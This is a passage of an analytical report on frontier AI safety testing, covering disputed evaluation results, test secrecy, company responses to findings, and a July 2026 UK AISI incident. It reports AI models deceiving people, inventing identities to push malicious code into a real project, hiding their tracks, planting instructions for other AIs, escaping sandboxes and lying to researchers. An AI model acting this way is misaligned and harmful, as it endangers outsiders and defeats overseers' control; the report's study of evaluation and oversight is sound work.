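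### Why OpenAI found the opposite

OpenAI had published a much more flattering comparison of the same two models in *GPT‑6 Astra*, when it released Astra. The comparison used a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI had built the test in response to an attack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
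|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI: carried out a full supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results could be accurate. OpenAI's test counted any step outside the authorised target, while UK AISI's figures cover only a long and elaborate attack. A model could learn to avoid obvious violations and still reason its way into less familiar ones. OpenAI's training may also have covered situations close to its own test. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to the training and the Hugging Face incident. It added that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. UK AISI's results, published 19 days later, support that warning.

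OpenAI had other evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The simulation is probably a better guide to daily office work than either test in the table, but a worse guide to unusual situations in which a model is under pressure to finish an impossible task. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that some of the improvements may be warning signs. Scores would improve in this way if a model had become safer, but also if it had become better at recognising tests, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

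The two organisations' disagreement is still useful, because readers who saw only OpenAI's result, a fall from 48% to zero, might reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If a developer can't show that its model will behave well, it can argue that the model is too weak to do catastrophic damage even if it behaves badly. UK AISI calls this an "inability" argument and published a template for one in 2024. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows how much currently depends on this kind of argument.

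Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that this was right, but it based that judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. METR also saw examples withheld from the public version, and these made it think less of Anthropic's monitoring than it would have from the public evidence alone.

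An inability argument requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but capability tests provide only a lower bound. Testers therefore have to argue that they tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, that the model didn't hold back, and that its best score is still below the danger level. This argument is plausible when a model fails even the easy parts of a task, and it was reasonable for most models in 2024. If a model has passed nearly every cyber test its developer can find, the argument has to rest on the few things the model still does badly, and the next model may do those well.

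METR's conclusion also applies only to the models Anthropic had in July. Even if it was entirely correct, it provides little reassurance about a much more capable successor.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

UK AISI gave the British government a similar warning about future models a month later. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set it out in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. The government published the letter the next day at Burnham's request, and he cited it before a parliamentary committee.

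The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the main passages. The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, partly because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of models improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

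The warning covers more than tests, since safety techniques include the training and safeguards that are supposed to make a model behave. It also concerns models that don't exist yet, so it is not a claim that today's tests are worthless. Still, the institute has had three years of access to leading models, and it told its own government that its field may not keep up. The institute has an interest in stressing a danger that it needs money to study. But METR reached a compatible view about one company's evidence, and OpenAI's findings about Astra point the same way, even though they reflected badly on the company.

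Burnham responded by calling for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget had provided another £500 million, to be split between frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Funding would pay for more people to read transcripts and build realistic tests, but it is less clear that it would lead to a way to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has noticed the test.

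### What an imperfect test is good for

Imperfect tests are easiest to justify when they reveal a problem. OpenAI's tests may have understated Astra's cyber ability, but the scores were high enough for a Critical rating, and OpenAI responded by isolating its internal systems more strictly and encrypting saved versions of the model. It would have had the same reasons to do so if Astra was more capable than the tests showed. UK AISI's simulations were also useful, even if Astra recognised some of them as tests, because they exposed a kind of behaviour that OpenAI's test had missed and showed that clearer instructions reduce it.

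Reassuring test results deserve much less trust than alarming ones. A low capability score may come from a weak test or a model that held back, and a propensity test may find no bad behaviour because the model recognised the test. This problem matters more as models pass more warning levels, because developers and governments increasingly need to know whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, not only when to raise an alarm. Current tests are poorly suited to answering that question. The directors' letter is therefore compatible with the case for testing, since tests can justify adding protections now even though they can't yet justify relaxing them for a stronger model.

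Developers could make propensity tests more trustworthy by sharing real tasks with institutes. OpenAI was able to build a simulation from 54,000 of its own coding tasks because it had the records. An institute has to invent its scenarios, and a model can probably recognise those more easily as tests. With a large set of real tasks, stripped of confidential details, UK AISI could mix a few risky situations into long stretches of ordinary work, and a model would find it harder to tell which situations were tests.

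## What has to be kept secret, and can it be kept safely?

If developers shared their real coding tasks with institutes, the institutes would have to keep them confidential, along with the dangerous questions, unreleased models and intelligence about attackers they already hold. Institutes and developers withhold information for four main reasons, and who they withhold it from depends on the reason.

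| Reason | Example | Who doesn't see it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | A question about making a nerve agent, or a working jailbreak | The public | Vetted testers and officials, and the developer if it needs the finding to fix its model |
| Contamination | Test questions that an institute hasn't published | The public and developers | The institute, and perhaps its partners |
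| Trade secrets | How a company trained its model | The public and rival companies | The developer, and evaluators on agreed terms |
| Classified information | Intelligence about a weapons programme | Anyone without clearance, including most company staff | Officials and others with clearance |

If a model answers a dangerous question, its developer may need to see the question to fix the problem. But the developer can then train the model to refuse that one question. This would contaminate the test, because a refusal next time would reveal little about how the model responds to similar questions. An institute can avoid this by sharing a few examples and keeping others on the same subject for a retest.

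Institutes don't normally give developers their test items, but developers can see some of them anyway. A closed model runs on the company's servers, so every question an institute asks passes through them. Even if the company agrees not to log UK AISI's queries, the institute has to trust it to keep that promise. With an open-weight model, an institute can avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers. Developers are also sometimes exceptions to the normal practice. For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic staff studied nine transcripts from one of UK AISI's cyber tests, so they know at least that task.

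Developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as a trade secret, so a company could use the label to hide an embarrassing result. It therefore helps when an evaluator such as METR states whether the redactions removed anything important.

Classification can hide a test's results as well as its questions, and American testing may be moving towards hiding results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out that month's executive order. The report is unconfirmed, and it credits CAISI with publishing more than 40 evaluations, whereas NIST had written only that CAISI had completed that many. If there was such an order, it allowed exceptions, because CAISI and UK AISI published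 their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. By November, however, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

### Publishing the method without the questions

Canada's institute has proposed a way to withhold dangerous material without asking readers to take the result entirely on trust. The proposal appears in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the Canadian government's industry department). Evaluators would publish as much as they safely can, including

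- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent,
- the method, including how they scored answers and how far people checked the automatic marks,
- the version of the model and its settings,
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and
- any ties to the developer.

The public version of a safety test would leave out dangerous questions and answers, the tricks that broke a model's safeguards, and enough of the test to keep it from contaminating training data. It would replace a dangerous dataset with a description of how the dataset was created and validated, perhaps with some invented examples. Developers and trusted governments could receive more than the public.

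To see how much a reader could still check, suppose an institute writes 400 chemistry questions, publishes 100 harmless ones and keeps the rest private. A year later, it reports the scores of a new model and of an older one that finished training before the 100 questions were published.

| | 100 published questions | 300 private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 50% |
| New model | 80% | 60% |
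| Human experts | Not tested | 45% |

The older model did equally well on both sets, so the two sets are probably about equally hard. The new model did 20 points better on the published questions, which is more than chance would easily explain. If the report states that the institute tested both models without safeguards, refusals can't explain the gap either. The new model had probably trained on some of the published questions, so its 60% on the unpublished questions is more reliable than its 80% on the published ones.

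The reader can also check the claim that the new model beats experts. With 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 54% to 66%, well above the experts' 45%. Suppose the report adds that chemists re-marked a sample of the model's answers and disagreed with the automatic grader on 10% of them. Even if all of those errors had favoured the model, its true score would be about 50%, still above the experts' score.

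But the reader can't tell whether the answer key is right, or whether the private questions resemble the problems a real attacker would face. Someone outside the institute has to see the questions to judge that. ISED's proposal would allow this, because another institute in the Network could review the questions as a trusted government body.

### Private test sets

ISED notes that evaluators are still debating how much of a test an institute should keep private, but thinks they need to withhold a large share to reduce contamination substantially. Developers can use even a published part of a test to generate similar questions and train their models on them. Some evaluators put a distinctive string of characters in published test data, which may let them detect later whether a model has trained on it but doesn't prevent that training.

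Private questions also become less secret with use. Each time an institute tests a closed model, it sends the questions to a company's servers, and each detailed report reveals a little more about them. The institute therefore needs a steady supply of new questions, which is expensive if experts have to write them. Because fewer people see private questions, an error in the answer key may also go unnoticed for years.

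NIST's new platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, will also grade models in selected areas on unseen data, as Kelley reported. NIST has long tested face recognition software similarly, by running companies' programs on images the companies have never seen. The advantage is that a body that doesn't sell models gives every model the same unfamiliar test.

How well the data stays secret will depend on where the models run. If NIST runs them on its own machines, the questions never leave NIST, but if it has to send the questions to the developers' servers, it faces the same logging problem as UK AISI. Keeping the data secret also can't stop a company from training a model heavily on the subjects it expects to come up. Such a model might score well on the test and much worse on anything slightly different.

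### When companies want to compare notes

Developers could learn a lot by sharing tests and findings, but competition law makes them cautious. American competition law, known as antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines which safety agreements might violate it. For example, if several companies agreed to pause development when a model crossed a danger threshold, they would also be agreeing to hold back products. A rival could also learn from detailed test results how good the next model is and roughly when it will launch.

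A rival learns very little about prices or plans from a description of a new jailbreak, so sharing one should be much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a release. But Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can deter companies even if their fears are exaggerated. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but they withdrew them in 2024. Felstead wants new guidance and suggests that Congress could protect safety work the way existing laws protect some joint research and information sharing.

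The law hasn't stopped all direct cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot alignment evaluation together in 2025. But companies more often use an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement that March. Very little is public about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't judge how much useful information companies share under it.

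A government institute can do a similar job. If UK AISI finds that one trick defeats two companies' filters, it can tell each company about its own weakness without revealing anything about the other's product. It can also turn what it learns from several companies into general advice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offered to help developers agree on technical practices but did not seek to make them compulsory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI is well placed to be an "honest broker" because neither of the two AI superpowers created it.

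Testing contractors pass on warnings too. Johnson, a CyberScoop reporter, quotes a company's blog post about an incident in a testing environment run by Irregular. Irregular had told the company that the problems were no longer active and that related incidents had involved other developers.

An exchange through an intermediary can still be illegal. If the Forum or a contractor passed launch dates and prices between rivals, a court could treat this as collusion. An intermediary that every developer trusts also ends up with secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target.

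### Outside testers as a security risk

The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, on the risks of giving outside evaluators access to models. The Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes Louise Marie Hurel, one of the study's researchers, as saying that the risks, which range from leaks of intellectual property to tampering with a model, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised".

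Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026 through an outside contractor, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Nothing in the summary suggests that the contractor was a safety tester, but testers need the same kind of access, often with fewer safeguards.

The worry in these cases is that people will get into a test system. UK AISI's most serious security incident, however, involved what the models did to people outside the test system.

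### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. In 122 runs across the two ranges, it asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the models had open internet access to download the tools a human attacker would use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both conditions as common in tests of frontier models.

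The problems began on Saturday 25 July. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The model also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

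On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. After reviewing all 122 runs, it published its findings on 4 August.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
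| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, so the nine runs were not independent. Most of the 17 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

### What harm did it do?

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The project's maintainer refused to approve the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped the institute remove what the agent had left on the platform and warn the users the agent had contacted.

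This is the institute's assessment of its own mistake, and in August it was still agreeing the scope of an independent review with METR. "No harm" also leaves out the time people spent dealing with a test they had never agreed to take part in. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

### Why it happened

In July, the agents used an internet connection that UK AISI had given them on purpose, rather than breaking out of their sandbox. The institute had worked on sandbox escapes earlier in the year, when it released a benchmark for them and used frontier models to search its own research platform's settings for mistakes.

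AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring of the tests, so it relied on general network monitoring, which raised an alert only after three days. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not previously seemed necessary.

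An error in the task instructions added to the problem. In a number of runs, it made success look impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended task. A nearly impossible task may push a model towards breaking rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

It was also unclear whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. To find out, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulated copies of the original. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

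In the copies, the targets really were simulated, so the model was right, but for bad reasons. In July the same kind of reasoning led it to attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Their advice also applies to GPT-6 Astra's attacks in UK AISI's September simulations, even if the model suspected a test.

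### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made the changes it promised, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Open internet access was standard in cyber tests | Staff must justify any internet access, and tighter controls limit what agents can reach |
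| General network monitoring, which noticed problems afterwards | Monitoring of each test as it runs, designed to flag or block actions outside the task |
| Test design assumed that models would stay within the task | Test design assumes that a capable model may not, and staff check that the intended solution works |

UK AISI already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. These controls make the tests somewhat less realistic, and cyber scores from after the incident may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Giving agents copies of the tools and websites they are likely to need can restore some realism, but nobody can predict everything a skilled attacker would look for.

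AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, takes the same approach, warning testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends keeping permissions narrow, using passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. In UK AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions reduced the attacks but didn't end them, which supports the warning about prompts.

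### Should developers hand over stronger models?

A developer might see the incident as a reason to keep its next model away from outside testers. UK AISI had switched off the filters on Anthropic's model and given it internet access, and the model deceived a stranger. If a stronger model had succeeded, the developer would have shared the blame and perhaps the legal costs.

But developers have had the same trouble in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests all built by the same evaluation partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and was online.

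Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. UK AISI took three days to notice its incident and another week to publish it. Withholding a model from the institute would therefore not have prevented Anthropic's problems, and might have delayed the discovery of Mythos 5's behaviour.

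There is no public evidence that the incident led the White House to ask for new models to bypass UK AISI in September. The official quoted by Kelly gave the developers' nationality as the reason. But the request came during the pause, so for the first week or so the institute couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on the new models anyway.

Developers still have good reason to ask how an institute will contain a stronger model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building offline environments for training and testing, then having the company's strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. An institute has far less computing power to search for such weaknesses, and it may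 be using older models to check a sandbox meant for a newer one. A developer could help by first using the new model to attack the institute's sandbox, with the filters still on and no outside connection.

Monitoring is harder to agree on, because a developer that watches an institute's queries might notice an attack before the institute does, but would also see the private test questions. If the developer keeps no logs, the questions are safer, but there is one fewer chance to catch a model that goes beyond what the test allows. As a compromise, the developer could run an automatic monitor that can stop a test and alert both sides without storing the queries or showing them to staff. The institute would have to trust that the monitor works as described, and would probably want to inspect it first.

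## Do companies act on what the institutes find?

Companies sometimes act quickly on the institutes' findings. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found in their products and explained how they had fixed them. There is no such public account for most of the serious problems that outside testers have reported.

### The repairs of 2025

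OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

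CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It mattered that CAISI's team also understood how to manipulate a model, because specialists who knew only conventional software security might have stopped at the first conclusion.

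The other project began in May 2025, when UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK AISI would try again. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of them led to product changes, better enforcement of OpenAI's rules, or more training for the classifiers that screen conversations.

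Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers, including versions that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before the company deployed those models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some weaknesses one at a time. But it rebuilt the structure of its safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges, because patching that jailbreak would have left similar ones working. Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account.

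| | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Unreleased safeguards, a helpful-only model, internal rules, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models | Early classifiers, models with different levels of protection, design documents and live classifier scores |
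| Response | Fixed the flaws | Changed the product, enforcement and classifiers | Patched some weaknesses, improved detection and redesigned the safeguards |
| Repair time | One business day | Not stated for individual repairs | Not stated |

Neither company listed model weights or activations among what it shared. For this work, the institutes mainly needed to know how the safeguards fitted together and to attack them one layer at a time. Anthropic let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. OpenAI switched off particular protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this kind of in-depth access made the evaluations possible.

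A real attacker has none of these advantages, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find from outside. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. In February 2026, however, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

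The companies wrote the detailed accounts of these repairs, and the institutes endorsed them in general terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations" and refers readers to the companies' posts. The companies therefore chose which findings to describe. OpenAI wrote that it had triaged UK AISI's reports by urgency, but it didn't state how many remained open.

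Companies also had good reason to make these repairs anyway. A company will want to fix a flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's browsing session, whoever finds it, and it can do so without withdrawing the product. A finding would better test a company's willingness to act if the remedy would cost it money, such as restricting a popular model or delaying a launch.

### The Belfer Center's count

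Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often companies respond to outside findings in general. Harvard's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, on 18 November 2026.

The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings.

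| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86%) |

An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This was a good standard because a company can't easily complain that critics invented it. The researchers also set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to pick the cases that would look worst.

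The study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. Suppose an institute reports that a company's filter misses a certain kind of question about toxins. A statement that the company is "always improving its filters" wouldn't count, because it isn't specific. A statement that it had retrained the filter because of the institute's report would count, if retraining was a proportionate remedy. If the company retrained the filter in the same week but never mentioned the report, the study would group it with companies that had done nothing.

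The researchers also looked for action by governments and found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action. Governments, like companies, left most findings without a documented response.

The 86% figure combines findings from all three kinds of evaluator, so it doesn't show how often companies ignore government institutes in particular. Companies may well respond to institutes more often than to other testers, since UK AISI was meeting OpenAI's engineers every week, whereas a university researcher who publishes a jailbreak may not know anyone at the company.

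### Does silence mean inaction?

A company that reports no repair hasn't necessarily ignored an institute's finding. OpenAI and Anthropic could have made their 2025 repairs without writing about them. A company may keep a repair quiet so that attackers don't learn what the old version missed. It may have found the weakness itself before the outside report arrived and see no reason to credit anyone else. It may also have replaced the model by the time the report appears. With an open-weight model, the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. And companies had only a few months to respond to the newest findings before the study came out.

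The researchers started from evaluators' published reports, which may also make companies look less responsive than they are. Institutes keep their most dangerous findings private, and companies may fix those fastest. A search of evaluators' reports could easily miss the repairs of September 2025, for example, because the institutes' announcements describe no particular flaw and the details are in the companies' posts.

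Even if companies dealt properly with all 25 findings to which they responded publicly, they would also need to have dealt with 65 of the other 154, or about two in five, without announcing it to reach half of the 179 significant findings. That is possible, but it would be a lot of safety work to keep quiet about, and companies like to publicise such work.

The study's definition could also make companies look better than they are. A company can document a specific change and credit the evaluator without fixing the problem. Unless somebody tests the change, the public record shows only that the company made it.

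Confidentiality explains much less of the companies' silence than it may seem to. A company has good reason to hide how a jailbreak works, but it can usually admit that one existed. Without helping an attacker, it could write that UK AISI reported a weakness in its biological safeguards in March, that it changed the safeguards in April, and that UK AISI could no longer exploit the weakness in May. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI disclosed the number of flaws, their likely effect, the attack's success rate and the repair time, but not how to repeat the attack. UK AISI also promised security changes after its July 2026 testing incident and later reported that it had made them.

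Outsiders usually cannot check a company's claim that it has made a confidential repair, and evaluators may not be free to tell them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations generally happen because a company invites or pays for them, so the company controls the terms. Those terms can limit what evaluators report. The US government's secrecy about testing makes this worse. In September 2026 it released 132 pages of records on its secret framework for evaluating frontier models, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

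The Belfer researchers concluded that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways that others can trace and verify. Their data support that conclusion well, but they don't show that companies left 86% of the significant problems unrepaired. Institutes could publish yearly totals of the weaknesses they reported to companies and how many were repaired, retested and still open. This would narrow the uncertainty without revealing anything about any particular jailbreak.

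### When a test stops a release

Companies sometimes act on tests even when that means giving up a planned release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found the model not quite safe enough. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

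*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that, in OpenAI's internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the cancellation seems to have delayed the company by only a few weeks rather than ended the product line. Even a delay that short matters when rivals release several models a year.

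OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. A developer's staff can test a model throughout its training, and they report to people who can stop a launch. An institute can only advise, and it may get the model a week before the planned release, when customers are waiting and the marketing is ready.

System cards suggest that companies rely mostly on their own evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and finds that 68% of the evaluations were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of the groups that help evaluate them. Classified or unpublished tests wouldn't appear in this count, so it may understate the role of government institutes.

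UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks on the same day that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both models had gone beyond their instructions, but Gangwar attributes the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to internal testing. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for more than three weeks by then. UK AISI had tested it before its release, but the publication date doesn't show when OpenAI first learned of the results, so it isn't clear whether the company launched the model despite a warning.

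A UK government factsheet credits UK AISI's work with helping companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". The 2025 accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe repairs made before and after release. They mention no launch delayed by an institute's finding, although they would have been a natural place to report one.

Such a delay would be hard to see from outside. Companies rarely announce release dates far in advance, the institute's results may be secret, and a company can explain a late launch in many ways. UK AISI's influence on the release of Claude Mythos Preview is similarly unclear. The institute tested the model before Anthropic released it to vetted partners only, but Anthropic's own cyber tests had already given the company enough reason to restrict it. The institute's results may have strengthened the case for caution, or Anthropic may already have decided to restrict the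 model.

### Duties to answer in other industries

In older industries, a company often has to respond to a safety finding. The Belfer researchers compared evaluators of AI with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if their industry had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

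The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but doesn't regulate airlines or aircraft makers. It can't order changes, but it has a right to an answer. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days under federal law to reply in writing, stating whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The duty to reply falls on the department, which can then use its own powers over the companies.

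Drug makers face more direct pressure. After an inspection, the US Food and Drug Administration may give a factory's managers a written list of problems. The company has 15 business days to respond if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency can inspect the factory again to check the corrections.

The work of 2025 included parts of such a system, but only because the companies agreed to it.

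| Mechanism | What it might require in AI | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A right to test the model and its safeguards | The companies chose to give access |
| Response | A written answer by a deadline, with reasons for any disagreement | OpenAI acted on CAISI's report within one business day |
| Remediation | A repair, or restrictions until there is one | The companies decided what to repair and how |
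| Verification | A retest by the institute | UK AISI repeatedly tested OpenAI's improved safeguards |
| Follow-up | Later checks that the repair still works | UK AISI's work with OpenAI continued through two product launches |

An AI finding is often harder to act on than a finding about a factory. If inspectors find dirty equipment, the company knows it has to clean it. An AI model's bad score may come from a faulty test, and a company required to eliminate every bad score may simply train the model to pass. It would therefore be better to require companies to respond to findings than to require them to comply. A company could dispute a finding, but it would have to explain why, and the institute could reply.

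The deadline would also need to suit the problem. Ninety days is a long time to leave a jailbreak working, but it may be too short to retrain a large model. One solution would be to require the company to give an initial answer within a few days and a repair plan later. If the danger was serious, the company could restrict the affected feature in the meantime.

Software security researchers follow a similar practice. They tell a product's maker about a flaw privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. In September 2025 UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. It would give companies a reason to answer reports. But publishing a jailbreak can be riskier than publishing an ordinary bug, because a patch may block the original trick but not close variants. An institute could disclose that a deadline had passed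 but withhold the trick.

If testing is voluntary, a duty to answer findings publicly could also discourage companies from inviting testers, since a company could avoid both the duty and the embarrassment by refusing to take part. The duty would work better if it applied to every frontier developer, as drug rules apply to every drug maker.

Illinois has moved a little in this direction. According to GovAI, the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their protections work. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. If a company's published framework included a procedure for dealing with institutes' findings, an auditor might be able to check whether the company had followed it. But the audit requirement doesn't itself oblige a company to fix a particular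 weakness.

Verification inside companies could help in the meantime. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 and also has staff working inside the company, so it may be able to see whether Anthropic changes its methods as well as its next report.

### From findings to standards

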